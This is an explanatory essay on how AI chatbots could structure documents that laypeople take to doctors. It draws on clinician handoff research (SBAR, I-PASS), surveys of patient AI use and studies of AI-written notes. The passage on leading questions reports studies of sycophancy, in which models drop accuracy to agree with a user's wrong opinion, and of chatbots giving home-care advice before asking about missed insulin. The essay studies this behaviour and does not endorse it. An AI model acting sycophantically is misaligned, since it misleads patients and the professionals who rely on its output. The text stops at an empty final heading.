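# How AI systems should write for a layperson who will take the output to a professional

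## What changes when a layperson carries an AI output to a professional?

Many people now consult an AI chatbot before they see a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer, and some take what it wrote to the appointment. This may be a summary of symptoms, a reading of a contract, or a list of possible causes for a crack in a wall. *When clients bring AI to the lawyer* (Ippolito, 2026) describes clients who arrive with prepared questions, interpretations of the law, a strategy, draft documents and a view of their own legal position.

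The layperson is the carrier, and the professional who reads the output and is responsible for what happens next is the receiving expert. A handoff document is a text that the AI system writes for the carrier to give to the receiving expert. Most chatbot answers are not handoff documents, because the chatbot wrote them for the carrier alone. This causes many of the problems that arise when a carrier takes an answer to a receiving expert.

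A patient who wants to understand a result can spend an evening at home reading a long explanation, but the doctor has to make a decision before the next patient comes in. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* describes Judith Miller, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin who had Anthropic's chatbot Claude explain an imaging result and went into the follow-up appointment feeling prepared to share in the decision. The article also includes the view of Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who thinks the trend of patients consulting chatbots is generally healthy. But he has 15 minutes for an appointment and sometimes expects to spend the first ten talking a patient out of what a chatbot advised.

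### How common the practice is

The best surveys measure what happens before and after the handoff more often than the handoff itself. KFF (2026), a non-profit health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. Among those who asked about physical health (29% of adults), 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About one adult in six (58% of 29%) could therefore have carried an AI output to a provider during the year, though this estimate doesn't measure how many mentioned the chatbot. KFF also found that 41% of users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to the chatbot.

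In a second poll, in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a late 2025 West Health-Gallup Center survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% said they used it to do their own research before seeing a doctor. But in a UK survey of 2,093 adults, King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% had used a chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another health service.

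Physicians learn about only some of their patients' AI use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians early that year. Thirty per cent thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never had a patient disclose it. In Saudi Arabia, Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, found that 262 of 393 physicians had met a patient who used AI for health information within six months. They recruited through social media, which may have attracted doctors interested in the subject.

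Company surveys report higher numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports that 42% of patients frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments. In a survey of 211 US providers by the software company Tebra, summarised in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report*, 38% said that patients regularly bring summaries written by ChatGPT. These surveys ask the question most directly, but both companies sell to the health industry, and their figures are hard to reconcile with the AMA's disclosure figures. Probably most physicians have now seen a patient who brought AI output, and far more patients consult a chatbot than tell their physicians.

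There are fewer figures for law. The law-reform charity JUSTICE, working with the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people across the UK. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those had discussed it with a chatbot. Some used the chatbot to check advice a lawyer had given them.

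### How professionals respond

Almalki and AlMubarak found that about three-quarters of Saudi physicians whose patients had brought them AI information say they discuss it during the visit. But 79% said these visits take more time, and 66% said they make clinical decisions harder. In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians thought patients' use of general chatbots for health was positive or made no difference. They were more divided about particular uses. Two-thirds were content for patients to ask about medications and side effects, but nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use chatbots to interpret radiology or pathology results.

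Patients' accounts are mostly favourable too, though the evidence is weak. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) asked 524 Americans how their doctor reacted when they discussed AI information; 58% chose a collaborative reaction and 6% a dismissive one. But the question assumed that such a conversation had taken place, and all 524 answered it, so some were probably imagining one.

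Doctors also describe harm. The Canadian Medical Association surveyed 645 physicians in April 2026, and 97% had at some point stepped in after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet (CP24, *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds*, 2026). That figure covers all online information, including AI output, so it doesn't show the chatbots' share.

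Doctors' behavior is better evidence than their stated views, and one large experiment measured it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China. They gave a randomly chosen half of the patients access to a chatbot before the appointment, and the same doctors saw both groups. Access cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic testing by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so the estimated effects among users are much larger, with a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing.

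Both changes matched the chatbot's advice, which attached cautions to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics and of traditional Chinese medicine, and recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. It is unclear whether patients were better off, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed and some of the extra tests may not have been. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot's advice can influence an expert's decision through the patient, even when the patient doesn't hand over any text.

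### An invented case

In this invented case, a 61-year-old has had swollen ankles and breathlessness on stairs for three weeks. The patient takes amlodipine, a blood-pressure medicine, and ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. A photo of the patient's blood test shows low haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells. The night before an appointment with a family doctor, the patient asks a chatbot for help preparing.

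The few facts in this case support several explanations. Low haemoglobin can cause breathlessness. Amlodipine often makes ankles swell without any heart trouble. Ibuprofen can cause fluid retention and slow bleeding in the stomach, which lowers haemoglobin. Heart failure would explain both the breathlessness and the swelling. A document that omits one of these facts, or links two of them too confidently, could mislead the doctor.

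### The chain from carrier to expert

The changes begin when the layperson describes the problem to the model, typically by leaving something out. Jordan Dale, a physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, has looked at the questions behind patients' AI diagnoses and noticed that patients forgot to list all their medications. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports his explanation that people type in whatever is easy to type. The 61-year-old might well mention amlodipine, which a doctor prescribed, but not think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine.

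Next the model asks questions and draws inferences. It can fail to ask something that a clinician would ask by habit, such as whether the breathlessness is worse lying flat, which would point towards the heart. It can also fill the gap with a guess. For example, it may infer a bleeding stomach from ibuprofen and low haemoglobin, which is only a reasonable suspicion. The slant that Chen and colleagues measured enters here too.

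When the model then writes its output, it can present a guess as a fact. "Breathlessness due to anaemia" combines a symptom the patient reported with an explanation the model supplied, and the result looks like a finding. Fluent prose makes it hard to tell the two apart. In *When Clients Bring Their Own AI* (2026), the lawyer Allan Ritchie describes receiving a large amount of confident-sounding, grammatical chatbot text from a client and deciding that unpacking everything unhelpful in it would probably waste time. He adds that the client had produced it by pasting privileged legal advice into a free chatbot, which has consequences for confidentiality that courts have begun to rule on.

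The layperson now decides what the professional sees. People print the part that frightened them, retell the answer from memory, or don't mention it. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. If the 61-year-old shows the doctor only the paragraph on anaemia, the doctor won't see the sensible remark about amlodipine and ankles two paragraphs further down.

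In the last step, the expert reads the output and acts on it, or has no time to read it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI (2026)* tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before clinic visits. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor had had no chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand, even though the study was designed to deliver them. An expert who does read the output may accept it without enough independent checking, which researchers call automation bias. Through anchoring, a first suggestion can also influence a later judgement even when the expert tries to think afresh. And a doctor who has seen too much bad chatbot advice may dismiss a good medication list along with a poor diagnosis.

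Errors made early in the process are the hardest for the expert to catch because nothing in the document reveals them. A document that doesn't mention ibuprofen looks the same whether the patient takes none, takes it but forgot to say so, or was never asked.

### Why this differs from an expert using the AI directly

Professionals use these systems themselves. In the AMA survey, 81% of physicians reported some use or awareness of AI in their practice. A doctor who types the question knows what it included, can add a drug it left out, and can challenge an answer that looks odd. The doctor loses most of these advantages when a patient brings in the answer.

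The receiving expert did not write the prompt, so Dale wants patients to walk through the whole exchange rather than show only the conclusion, Benton reports. In Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), Robert Shpiner of UCLA's medical school also wants to hear what patients asked, because he treats the AI search as part of their history. A question about brain cancer may come from having a parent who died young, which is worth knowing even if the chatbot's reply was useless. But reading a full chat takes minutes, and Shpiner too has only 15 per visit.

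The professional also can't easily question the model, because the conversation sits in the layperson's account. Consumer health chatbots fall outside HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. According to Dale, that makes clinicians reluctant to consult the chatbot with a patient about the patient's records.

The layperson can answer some of the professional's questions, but often not the ones the text raises. For example, a 61-year-old patient with swollen ankles cannot explain why the document puts anaemia ahead of heart failure, except to say that the chatbot wrote it that way. But the patient can say exactly when the swelling began and how many ibuprofen tablets they usually take a day, and the doctor can examine the ankles and repeat the blood test. So a useful document directs the doctor to what the patient, the records and the examination can confirm, and relies as little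 as possible on claims that cannot be checked without the model.

### The terms of checking

The receiving expert audits the document by checking whether its statements are correct and complete. Correctness is easier to check because the doctor can compare, for example, a haemoglobin value in the document with the photo. To check completeness, the doctor has to look for what is missing, such as a drug, a symptom or a date.

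A professional can audit an output faster if it shows the provenance of each statement, meaning where the statement came from. A statement may come from the carrier's own words ("my ankles are swollen"), a document (the photographed blood test), a published source (a drug reference that lists ankle swelling under amlodipine), or the model's inference (that the low haemoglobin explains the breathlessness). A doctor would check each differently, by asking the patient, looking at the photo, opening the reference, or thinking through the inference.

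An uncertainty disclosure states how likely a claim is to be wrong or what is not known. Examples are "heart failure is possible but less likely" and "the photo does not show the date of the test". The first is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct.

A reasoning trace is the series of steps, in full or in summary, that a model writes between the question and its answer. For the 61-year-old, it might go from low haemoglobin to anaemia, from ibuprofen to possible bleeding, and then to a suggestion about which tests to discuss. The trace looks like the explanation that the person carrying the output cannot give, but it explains the answer only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the written steps report what actually led the model to that answer. A doctor cannot judge from the page how faithful the trace is.

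## What do handoffs between clinicians show about structure?

Hospitals face a version of this problem when a doctor's shift ends and a colleague takes over patients they may never have met. The colleague has to rely on what the departing doctor wrote and said. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety research by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a handoff as "a standardized method for transferring information, along with authority and responsibility".

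Handoffs fail when the sender leaves out something important, or passes on something wrong or out of date. Night shifts are especially risky because the night doctor looks after more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision (*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*). *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which junior doctors preparing handoffs tended to rely on memory for facts that took longer to look up, and made more errors as a result.

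The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimates that communication failures contributed to 30% of malpractice claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years. Those figures, which AHRQ quotes, include communication failures outside handoffs. The harm from handoffs alone is hard to estimate because a bad handoff is usually one failure among several.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Most attempts to improve handoffs give the sender a fixed list of headings. One such list is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The situation is why the sender is making contact now. The background is the history the receiver needs, such as earlier illnesses, medicines and test results. The assessment is what the sender thinks is wrong, and the recommendation is what the sender wants the receiver to do.

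Suppose the 61-year-old with swollen ankles is in hospital, and a nurse phones the doctor. The nurse might report that the breathlessness is getting worse (situation), mention the amlodipine, the ibuprofen and the low haemoglobin, say that the patient may be bleeding (assessment), and ask the doctor to come within the hour (recommendation). Without the last two headings, a worried nurse could list facts and leave the doctor to guess why the nurse called.

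I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. Illness severity comes first because a doctor who takes over many patients needs to know whom to see first. The patient summary covers the events that led to admission, what has happened in hospital since, the current assessment and the plan.

The action list sets out the jobs still to do. Researchers in the main I-PASS study counted "nothing to do" as a complete action list when they scored written handoffs. In a chatbot's document, a written "none" under medicines would likewise show that the question had come up.

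Contingency planning tells the receiver what may go wrong and what to do then, usually as an if/then statement such as "if the next haemoglobin result is lower, call the gastroenterologist on duty". The departing doctor knows the patient and has had all day to think, while the night doctor may have two minutes at 3 a.m. The if/then statement lets the night doctor use a decision made under better conditions. Doctors often leave contingency plans out. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) found that before any training, only 24% of the written handoffs sampled usually or always included good ones. A chatbot summary is likely to leave them out as well, because a summary describes what has already happened.

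In synthesis by the receiver, the doctor taking over repeats the main points back and asks questions, and the sender corrects any mistakes. Pilots and nuclear plant operators do the same with critical instructions. The other parts of I-PASS guard against omissions, but synthesis also catches misunderstandings, since a colleague can misread even a complete and accurate note. This step can't be part of a document because it happens between two people after the sender has finished writing.

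### What the studies found

The best-known evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff programme to residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards in nine hospitals. They compared the six months before the programme with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change.

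The researchers did not randomise hospitals, so errors could have fallen for other reasons, such as another safety project that started in the same year. But the rate of harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before the programme and 2.8 after), which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had begun, but the physicians who classified each incident did not know which period it came from.

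Better handoffs did not guarantee fewer errors. Both written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but AHRQ notes that medication errors did not fall and that three of the hospitals had no significant drop in errors. One of those three recorded more errors than before.

Starmer and colleagues then took the programme to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and wards for adults. Major harms that residents blamed on a bad handoff fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and minor harms fell from 17.5 to 9.3, a 47% drop in each. This evidence is weaker than the nine-hospital study's because the residents reported the harms themselves in a survey, knew that the programme had started, and returned only 59% of the forms. The hospitals had also applied to take part. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, but a separate team analysed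 the data.

The 32-hospital study has more convincing evidence on behaviour. The share of written handoffs that usually or always had every key element rose from 10% to 74%, and the share with good contingency plans rose from 24% to 73%. Observers rated 83% of receivers' syntheses very good or excellent, up from 31%.

Randomised trials give less support for I-PASS. AHRQ found only two, and neither showed a statistically significant effect on patients' clinical outcomes. AHRQ still rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate, partly because better communication has only a weak effect on many of the outcomes these trials measured, such as length of stay.

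That explanation fits one of the two trials poorly. That trial took place in six children's intensive care units in Argentina and counted preventable adverse events directly. Staff followed the I-PASS format more closely after the programme began, but the rate of preventable events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without it. The margin of error ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the programme could still have had a modest benefit. Intensive care staff may also be so careful already that their handoffs have less room to improve. Still, AHRQ points out that almost all of the evidence that I-PASS prevents harm comes from the people who developed it.

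The evidence for SBAR is weaker, and AHRQ rates it as low. It relies mainly on an earlier systematic review made up mostly of before-and-after studies, a third of which found no benefit. NHS Scotland's *Handover communication* reports that structured handovers in general improve the quality and quantity of the information passed on, but that studies have not shown an effect on outcomes such as mortality. So structure changes what clinicians tell each other, and a full programme built around it probably prevents some errors, though how many is uncertain.

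### How much of the effect comes from the format?

In the nine-hospital study, I-PASS combined a list of headings with training for residents and senior doctors. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play, and had a computer module for private study. Senior doctors learned to watch handoffs and give feedback. Each hospital also ran a publicity campaign, and every handoff had a spoken part as well as a written one. The hospitals introduced all of these together, so the study can't show how much the written format contributed.

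A few smaller studies come closer to testing the format by itself. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's department that already used I-PASS and gave its residents an electronic tool called CORES. With the tool, 87% of handoffs included contingency planning, but only 25% included synthesis by the receiver and 13% included illness severity. After the team retrained the residents, synthesis rose to only 37% and illness severity stayed at 13%. Even with both the tool and the retraining, compliance did not return to the high level that followed the original programme.

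A German trial that AHRQ reviewed gave intensive care doctors an extended SBAR checklist on a tablet, with only brief instructions. In the control periods, the doctors used the same tablet with an unrelated checklist, so this is the clearest test of a format without much training. Across 1,038 admissions, mortality, length of stay and readmission to intensive care did not differ significantly. Patients had better organ-failure scores in their first 24 hours when doctors used the SBAR checklist, but the researchers called the trial a pilot.

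Other studies show that a format may change little about what people say. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* compared recordings of emergency doctors handing patients over to hospital physicians, 110 from before the department adopted an extended SBAR and 110 from after. Doctors gave a working diagnosis in about 95% of handoffs in both periods. They mentioned how severe the illness was in 7% before and 15% after, a difference that could be due to chance. A review of 28 SBAR studies, which AHRQ also describes, found large improvements in how closely people followed the format in classrooms, but only small to moderate ones in clinical settings.

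A format can also last without visible effect on patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine written elements were still better 18 months after the programme began. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so the result doesn't show that the better notes were useless.

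None of these studies compares the full programme with the format alone in the same hospitals. Together, they suggest that headings can improve the written content but do much less to make the receiver respond. Training, observation and conversation probably account for much of any safety benefit.

### Handoff notes written by AI

An AI system can fill in every heading each time, without a workshop. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this for patients moving from an emergency department to a hospital ward. They adapted Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, using records from a New York hospital. Three emergency physicians then rated its notes and physicians' notes for 50 patients on a five-point scale. The AI notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and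 4.50 for the physicians' notes.

The kinds of error are more informative than the averages. Invented facts were rare, and the raters thought they posed little or no risk. Missing information and faulty logic were worse. The AI notes received the second-worst safety score in 8.7% of ratings for missing information and 7.3% for faulty logic, while no physician's note received that score for either. The raters did not judge any error life-threatening. Automatic measures of text quality favoured the AI notes, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the AI wrote better handoffs. Those measures give higher scores for detail and similarity to the source, whereas physicians write in shorthand.

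Llama 2 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. A later study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), tested summaries written in the I-PASS order by GPT-4, which is now also outdated. Emergency clinicians reviewed 50 summaries during their shifts and gave a median score of four out of five for quality and usefulness. They raised safety concerns about 6% of cases. Some summaries left out relevant medicines or laboratory results, and in others the clinicians disagreed with how the AI described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. The reviewers all worked on the sending side, and the researchers did not ask the receiving doctors. Because the reviewers knew the patients, they could spot omissions that a doctor on the ward could not easily have noticed.

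Research on discharge summaries, which pass information from the hospital to whoever treats the patient next, supports the same conclusion. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI and physician versions for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers liked both about equally, but the AI versions contained more errors. Scores for potential harm were low for both, averaging 0.84 for the AI versions and 0.36 for the physicians' versions on a scale from 0 to 7.

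The results look better when a doctor edits the draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that notes physicians wrote with AI help were more complete and more correct than notes they wrote alone. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. In a more recent study of everyday use, physicians kept AI-generated text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. Missing details remained the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

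Better models will probably make fewer logical errors and may overlook less of what is in a record, but they can't report a fact that nobody recorded. Hartman and colleagues observed that physicians' notes often contained information that was missing from the source notes, presumably because the physicians had seen the patients.

Bishop and colleagues tried to deal with this by combining two incomplete accounts. Their participants worked on several tasks under time pressure, with interruptions, and then wrote a report for an imagined successor. The system compared each report with the computer's log, marked conflicts and recorded where each fact came from. A language model then wrote the final handover. By the researchers' estimate, these handovers were about as useful as those from a model that only summarised the same two sources, and they contained much less misinformation. The participants'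 reports also included advice on strategy that the log lacked. The test covered only 13 cases, none of them medical, and nobody tried to resume the work from the handovers. But a patient's story and a photographed blood test are also two incomplete accounts of the same thing, and a chatbot that blends them into smooth prose can hide a disagreement between them.

### What carries over to a layperson's document

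Fixed headings are the easiest part of clinician handoffs for a chatbot to adopt. Much of the I-PASS training exists to get busy doctors to complete every heading, which a chatbot can do without being tired or rushed. If the chatbot also has to write "none" or "not asked" under any heading it would otherwise leave blank, the family doctor can tell whether there was nothing to report or the question was never asked.

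Contingency statements need more adapting. In a hospital, the sender has examined the patient and has the authority to make a plan. A chatbot has no examination or authority to support an instruction such as "arrange an endoscopy if the haemoglobin has dropped", and a family doctor already knows what to do about falling haemoglobin. A condition about the facts would help more, such as "if the blood test was taken before the patient started ibuprofen, ibuprofen does not explain the low haemoglobin". The doctor can check that with one question. The patient needs a different kind of if/then statement, about which symptoms require urgent care before the appointment.

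The same difference in standing affects SBAR's assessment and recommendation. Bishop and colleagues contrast SBAR, which asks for an interpretation of the patient's condition, with air traffic controllers' checklists, which pass on separate facts such as the runway in use and leave the interpretation to the receiver. A professional has more reason to believe a layperson's document on separate facts, such as doses and dates, than on interpretation, because the patient can vouch for those facts.

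Synthesis by the receiver is only partly possible here. The doctor can repeat the story back to the patient, who can correct the facts but can't vouch for the chatbot's inferences. The chatbot could do some of the checking earlier by repeating the facts to the patient and asking for corrections before it writes the document. This would catch the chatbot's misunderstandings, but not a drug the patient had forgotten. None of the handoff studies tested this.

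A chatbot also can't replace the training that sender and receiver share. Hospital residents learn one format, use it every day and get feedback from senior colleagues. A family doctor may see a different layout from every patient who brings a chatbot's summary, so the headings have to make sense to someone who has never seen them. A heading such as "Medicines taken in the past month" will be clearer than a letter from a mnemonic.

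The setting also differs. The studies in AHRQ's review mostly concern doctors who change shifts on the same ward, share the patient's record and can usually phone each other. A patient who brings a document to a clinic is closer to one who moves between departments, where a new team takes over and provides a different kind of care. So the 23% fall in errors in the nine-hospital study is no guide to how much a well-structured chatbot document would help. The family doctor also takes on responsibility for the patient when no colleague is accountable for what the document says.

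## What is lost or distorted before the expert sees the document?

A chatbot has only what the layperson typed or uploaded, and good headings can't make up for missing facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) measured how much information is lost when laypeople describe a medical problem to a chatbot and then act on its answer.

### What people told the chatbot and what they took from it

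Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In late 2024, 1,298 people in the UK played the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

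Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

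Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text. People then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with a gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache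 came on suddenly, a detail any emergency doctor would ask about, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model.

People were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions that people listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

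The participants had every fact on the page in front of them and still left some out. Real patients can also forget facts, but they may try harder than a volunteer paid £2.25. Some of the gap may also come from the questions people asked. The models working alone received a direct request to name conditions, while several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

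A handoff document could prevent much of the loss between the model and the doctor, because the doctor would read the model's suggestions instead of hearing the ones the patient remembered. The doctor would then have to sort the good suggestions from the bad, but is better at this than the patient.

### Do newer models close the gap?

All three models are now out of date. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its current models answer health questions significantly better than the one tested. Newer models do perform well on their own. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave exact or acceptable advice on urgency in 88.7% of its responses to respiratory questions.

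But a model with more medical knowledge still has to find out what the user left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It used four written cases in which a patient starts with a vague message and reveals the danger later. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and later reveals that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. Once the patient mentioned the missed dose, all three models recognised the emergency, so they had the medical knowledge but had been missing that fact.

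Across the four cases, nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The test was small, with invented patients and one run of each case, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

There is less evidence from real people using newer models. In a randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged urgency correctly 54.8% of the time before using ChatGPT and 54.2% afterwards, but that result also depends on the version they used. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare DeepSeek's chatbot with a search engine. That trial finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to have been published. The percentages from Bean and colleagues are therefore a poor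 guide to current chatbots, though people probably still leave things out and overlook good advice.

### How a leading question shapes the answer

The way users ask also influences the answer. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 real conversations about health and found missing context and leading questions of a kind that can induce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

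*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) measured how a user's stated opinion affected 14 models' answers to 42,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question without an opinion from the user, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. All 14 did best with the correct opinion and worst with the incorrect one. The wording that reduced accuracy most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut it from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points.

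The 29-point drop probably overstates the danger, because a model could read "What do we think?" as a request to repeat the opinion it had just received. When users wrote "we think" but asked what the model thought, the drop was no larger than the one for the unnamed expert. The questions were mostly trivia and school science, and all the models had open weights, so the results may not transfer to a medical conversation with a leading commercial chatbot. Carriers can still use the finding that an opinion the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence.

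Asking a question also seems safer than making a statement. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user's message wasn't a question, and more so when it was in the first person. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the effects of framing to develop ways of reducing sycophancy.

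In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on cases where doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the shifted recommendations stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and only about half moved towards less urgent care. The effect was not significant in clear-cut cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's multiple-choice format contributed to the errors it found, so the results might have been different in a free conversation.

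Sycophancy may be less common in everyday use than these experiments suggest. An Anthropic analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. People may not notice it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies in which people became more certain of their views after talking to a sycophantic model, and rated such models as less biased.

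Suppose the 61-year-old types, "I'm sure it's just my blood pressure pills making my ankles swell, isn't it?" The chatbot may agree and put amlodipine at the top of the document. The doctor then gets the same theory from the patient and the document, and could mistake one opinion for two. To prevent this, the chatbot can quote the patient's opening question in the document and state the patient's theory separately from the facts. It could also draft its list of causes from the facts, without seeing the theory.

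### What happens to documents that patients carry

People may not bring even a good document to the appointment. Health services have long experience of this problem with patient-held records, such as booklets, logbooks and copies of clinic letters. In Japan, many patients have a book that lists their medicines. *Medication adherence among Japanese patients with developmental disabilities* surveyed 190 people who had one. About 60% almost always brought it to medical appointments and another 20% often did, but 12% frequently didn't and 9% never did. These figures are patients' own estimates, and this group may find appointments harder than most people do.

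*Revisiting the use and effectiveness of patient-held records in rural Malawi* found that patients often lost or damaged their booklets, and some had several. *Exploring Factors Affecting Health Care Providers' Behaviors for Maintaining Continuity of Care* reports that clinics in Kerala, India, sometimes ran out of booklets and asked patients to buy notebooks instead. Keeping the document on a phone avoids some of these problems but makes duplicates easy to create. A patient who asks a chatbot for three summaries in a week may show the doctor the oldest one, so each version needs a date.

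Professionals don't necessarily use what patients bring. *Patient and service-related barriers and facitators to the acceptance and use* summarises a review of 14 studies of patient-held records in areas such as diabetes, cancer, stroke and mental health. The review found little evidence that the records worked, and patients and staff noticed no benefit over normal care. In two studies, staff resisted using the records because they already had too much work. Many of the studies were biased and most lasted only three to six months, so they may have missed slower benefits. Joseph, Greenfield and colleagues (2023), in *Patients', carers' and healthcare providers' views of patient‐held health records in Kerala*, note that opinions on effectiveness conflict except in maternal and child care. Maternity care may be an exception because clinics expect the booklet and write in it themselves. Family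 doctors don't expect a document from a chatbot, so they need to see within seconds that it is useful.

Patients also withhold information on purpose. In Malawi, people on HIV treatment had separate confidential booklets and showed them only to HIV staff. One participant in the experiment by Bean and colleagues held back a fact to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right. Patients have every right to delete something from a handoff document, and may have a good reason, but a deletion can make a remaining statement false. If a patient removes an HIV medicine, for example, the document must no longer describe the list of medicines as complete.

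### Asking before answering

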